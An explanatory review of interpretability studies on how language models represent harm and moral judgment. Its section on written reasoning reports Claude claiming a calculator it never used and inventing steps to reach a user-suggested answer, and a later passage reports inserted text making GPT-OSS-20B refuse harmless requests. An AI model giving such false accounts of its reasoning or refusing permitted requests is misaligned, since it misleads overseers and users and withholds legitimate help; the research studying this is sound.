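Refusal is at most a small part of ethical reasoning, which also has to cover what people should do. One way to study this is to train a model only to judge dilemmas and keep it small enough to examine in full. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. The model's input is the number of each of 23 kinds of character (such as doctor, criminal or cat) on each side, rather than sentences. It matched people's choices 77 per cent of the time.

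Adding a pregnant woman to one side raised the model's preference for that side by about 12 percentage points, while adding a criminal lowered it by 10. The researchers also compared attention weights with several biases. Bias about criminal status was concentrated in the first layer, and bias in favour of humans over animals in the second. The evidence for these locations is correlational, so it is weaker than the evidence from adding characters.

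To look for a circuit, the researchers gave each kind of character a weight based on the model's own choices, and added up the weights to predict which side it would prefer. They then searched for neurons that carried this prediction. A set of 45 out of 256 neurons in the second layer's MLP did so with about 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers switched these neurons off, the model's agreement with the weighted sum fell only from 92.1 to 90.8 per cent. Always choosing the more common side would give 77.7 per cent, so the circuit accounts for

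1.2 / 14.4 ≈ 8 per cent

of the model's advantage over that rule. Switching off random sets of the same size had almost no effect, so the 45 neurons do contribute something. But even in a model this small, the neurons from which the verdict was easiest to read did little of the work.

Even a better circuit for Moral Machine dilemmas wouldn't supply a concept of harm, because somebody dies in every dilemma. The model learns only whose deaths people would rather avoid and never has to distinguish harm from its absence.

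### Moral neurons and ethical frameworks

In *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) searched ordinary language models for neurons that respond to moral content. They wrote pairs of similar statements expressing opposite moral views, such as that we should help a stranger in distress and that it is fine to ignore the stranger. They called a neuron "moral" if it was more active on the moral statement in at least 55 to 60 per cent of pairs and the difference exceeded a small threshold, and "immoral" if it met the same criteria for the immoral statement.

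The consistency rule is lenient. With 50 pairs, about one in five neurons with no real preference would favour one side at least 60 per cent of the time. In a model with 100,000 such neurons, about 20,000 would pass by chance before the size threshold removed some of them. The selection alone is therefore poor evidence of specialised neurons.

The interventions are more informative. The clearest neurons were for care, sanctity and liberty. Switching off care neurons made some models' replies less empathetic, and strengthening them sometimes had the opposite effect. Results varied between moral domains. Some sanctity neurons also handled punctuation or sentence structure, so switching them off could make the text less coherent. Schacht and Lanquillon also note that their best neuron descriptions are often specific, such as "expressions of harm toward vulnerable groups" rather than "harm".

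In later work, *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) tested whether models represent different ways of reasoning about right and wrong. The study paired everyday scenarios with questions about whether an act was acceptable, which mentioned either a social rule or the outcomes for the people involved. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one direction tracked the kind of question and another, almost unrelated direction tracked whether the act was permissible. Steering along the first direction shifted answers more than twice as much as steering along random directions.

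Neither direction is clearly part of the circuit. Deleting both had almost no selective effect on the judgments, so Shi claims only that they are sufficient to shift a judgment, not that they are necessary for one. The question-type probe was perfect on familiar wording but got only 19 of 32 newly written questions right, while a simple keyword detector got 24. Guessing would get 19 or more right about one time in five.

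Shi's best evidence that steering doesn't simply push answers towards "acceptable" comes from ten pairs of questions in which the rule and the outcomes supported opposite verdicts. Steering corrected three of the answers about rules and changed none of those about outcomes. But Shi says the unchanged answers may have been too confident to flip, in which case a general push towards "acceptable" could have produced the same pattern.

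Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, come closer to a causal map. They compared utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their total consequences, with deontological reasoning, which judges them by duties and rules. They looked for layers where both kinds of reasoning used the same attention heads but then relied on different MLP units. Blocking the route from the shared heads to one framework's units made the model favour the other framework.

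This experiment relies heavily on the words "utilitarian" and "deontology". Yuan and colleagues chose the MLP units by how strongly they pointed towards the name of a framework, then measured success largely by which name appeared in the answer or was likely to come next. They also report a human evaluation that supports the method, but part of the effect could still be on the label the model gives its reasoning rather than on the reasoning itself. Harm also matters to both frameworks, so a route that separates them needn't be where the model represents harm.

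### Watching moral reasoning without changing it

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models answer 1,200 moral scenarios in four written steps. A second model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories. The theory with the most points changed in about 55 to 58 per cent of transitions between steps. However, the leading theory typically received only about 35 points, so a small change in the scoring could change which theory led.

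Probes on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B could partly predict the mixture of theories from the activations. Their error was 17 to 22 per cent lower than with a guess based only on the step number. The best layer was 63 of 81 in Llama and 17 in Qwen, but many other layers were nearly as good. Because the researchers took each activation at the end of a written step, the probes may only be detecting the words the model has just produced. Comparing them with a classifier given only those words would help show whether the probes detect anything more.

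The steering results are inconclusive too. In both models, answers that used one theory throughout were slightly more accurate than answers that switched between theories. Steering widened this gap in Qwen from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points and eliminated it in Llama. The steered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which could have caused some of the difference. In a separate test, the layers where steering seemed most promising were not the ones where the probes worked best, but this test only edited saved activations without running the rest of the model.

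In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) used Transluce, a platform that gives each neuron an AI-written description, to list the neurons that were unusually active on 54 moral prompts. They called a neuron ethics-related if its description contained a word such as "moral", "harm", "fair" or "bias", after removing some obvious mistakes. They made no interventions on the model.

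About 5 per cent of the listed neurons were ethics-related whatever the type of prompt. But in 31 versions of the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves five, the first ethics-related neuron was typically third on the list, compared with ninth for the other prompts. The versions changed either the method of stopping the trolley or the identity of the people, and neither change had a detectable effect on this ranking. The model recommended intervening in 19 versions, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in 11.

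Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's surface vocabulary may determine which features dominate, and that the model then answers within that frame. They present this as a hypothesis because a neuron can rank highly without affecting the verdict, and the small share of ethics-related neurons could still have a large effect. The lists also combine activity from the prompt and the reply, so a neuron may rank highly because the model was already writing about harm. The platform recorded neurons and verdicts in separate runs, so nobody can match a list to a particular answer.

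### Where the two lines of research meet

Researchers have mapped harm detection better than moral judgment, partly because harm detection is easier to study. Claude's refusals usually start with the same word, which gives an attribution graph an obvious starting point, and a two-choice question has one right answer that researchers can restore. A moral verdict may develop over hundreds of words, and people disagree about which verdict is correct. But the maps of harm detection are incomplete, and the two best ones cover a single model. Most intervention studies of moral judgment show that a component can shift the output but don't trace how the model normally reaches a verdict.

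The most direct link between refusal and moral judgment comes from Reblitz-Richardson's copying experiment, which measured both. Refusal in OLMo 3 used little moral information besides the harm signal, and about three-quarters of what affected refusal lay outside the 16 moral directions. If that is typical, a complete refusal circuit would reveal little about how a model weighs a promise against an injury.

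OLMo may not be typical. In Llama 3.1, the moral directions mattered about as much for judgment (79 per cent of the effect) as for refusal (85 per cent), so judgment and refusal may have much more in common in that model. The evidence from OLMo is also indirect, because the experiment measured scores along internal directions for refusal and judgment rather than the model's written replies. OLMo refused only about 17 per cent of even the most clearly harmful requests, so changes in its behaviour would have been hard to detect.

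### Whether written reasoning reflects the process

Researchers could study a model's concept of harm by reading its explanations of moral verdicts, without tracing circuits, if those explanations accurately described how it reached them. Lindsey and colleagues checked Claude's written reasoning on arithmetic problems and found it accurate in some cases but not others. When Claude wrote out the square root of 0.64, the graph of its internal computation showed it computing the square root of 64, as the text claimed. For the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator, but the graph contained no sign of any calculation. When the user suggested an answer, Claude worked backwards from it to produce steps that would lead to it, and changing the suggestion changed the steps. A model could justify a moral verdict in the same way, but nobody has published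 a comparable graph for a moral dilemma.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, found reasons to doubt language models' moral reasoning by studying only their answers. They collected more than 600 answers to six dilemmas from 13 models and had another model classify the reasoning by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the answers, compared with about 20 per cent for people, and the average stage hardly changed from one dilemma to another. Some models also gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues associate with lower stages. The researchers suggest that training has taught models to sound morally mature without making their reasoning equally mature.

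That may be right, but the evidence doesn't show it. A model that learned from philosophy books could use principled language for every dilemma and still base its choices on those principles. The mismatch between reasons and choices is also hard to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages classify people's stated reasons, and people at the same stage can defend opposite choices.

Written reasoning can at least affect a decision. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasons in text before it answers, and Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into that text. An analysis claiming that a harmless request was harmful led the model to refuse in all seven cases tested. Arguments in the other direction changed six of ten refusals, and five of ten in a repeat test. The samples are small, and the inserted text came from outside the model. The model's own written reasoning could still leave out much of what determines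 its answer.
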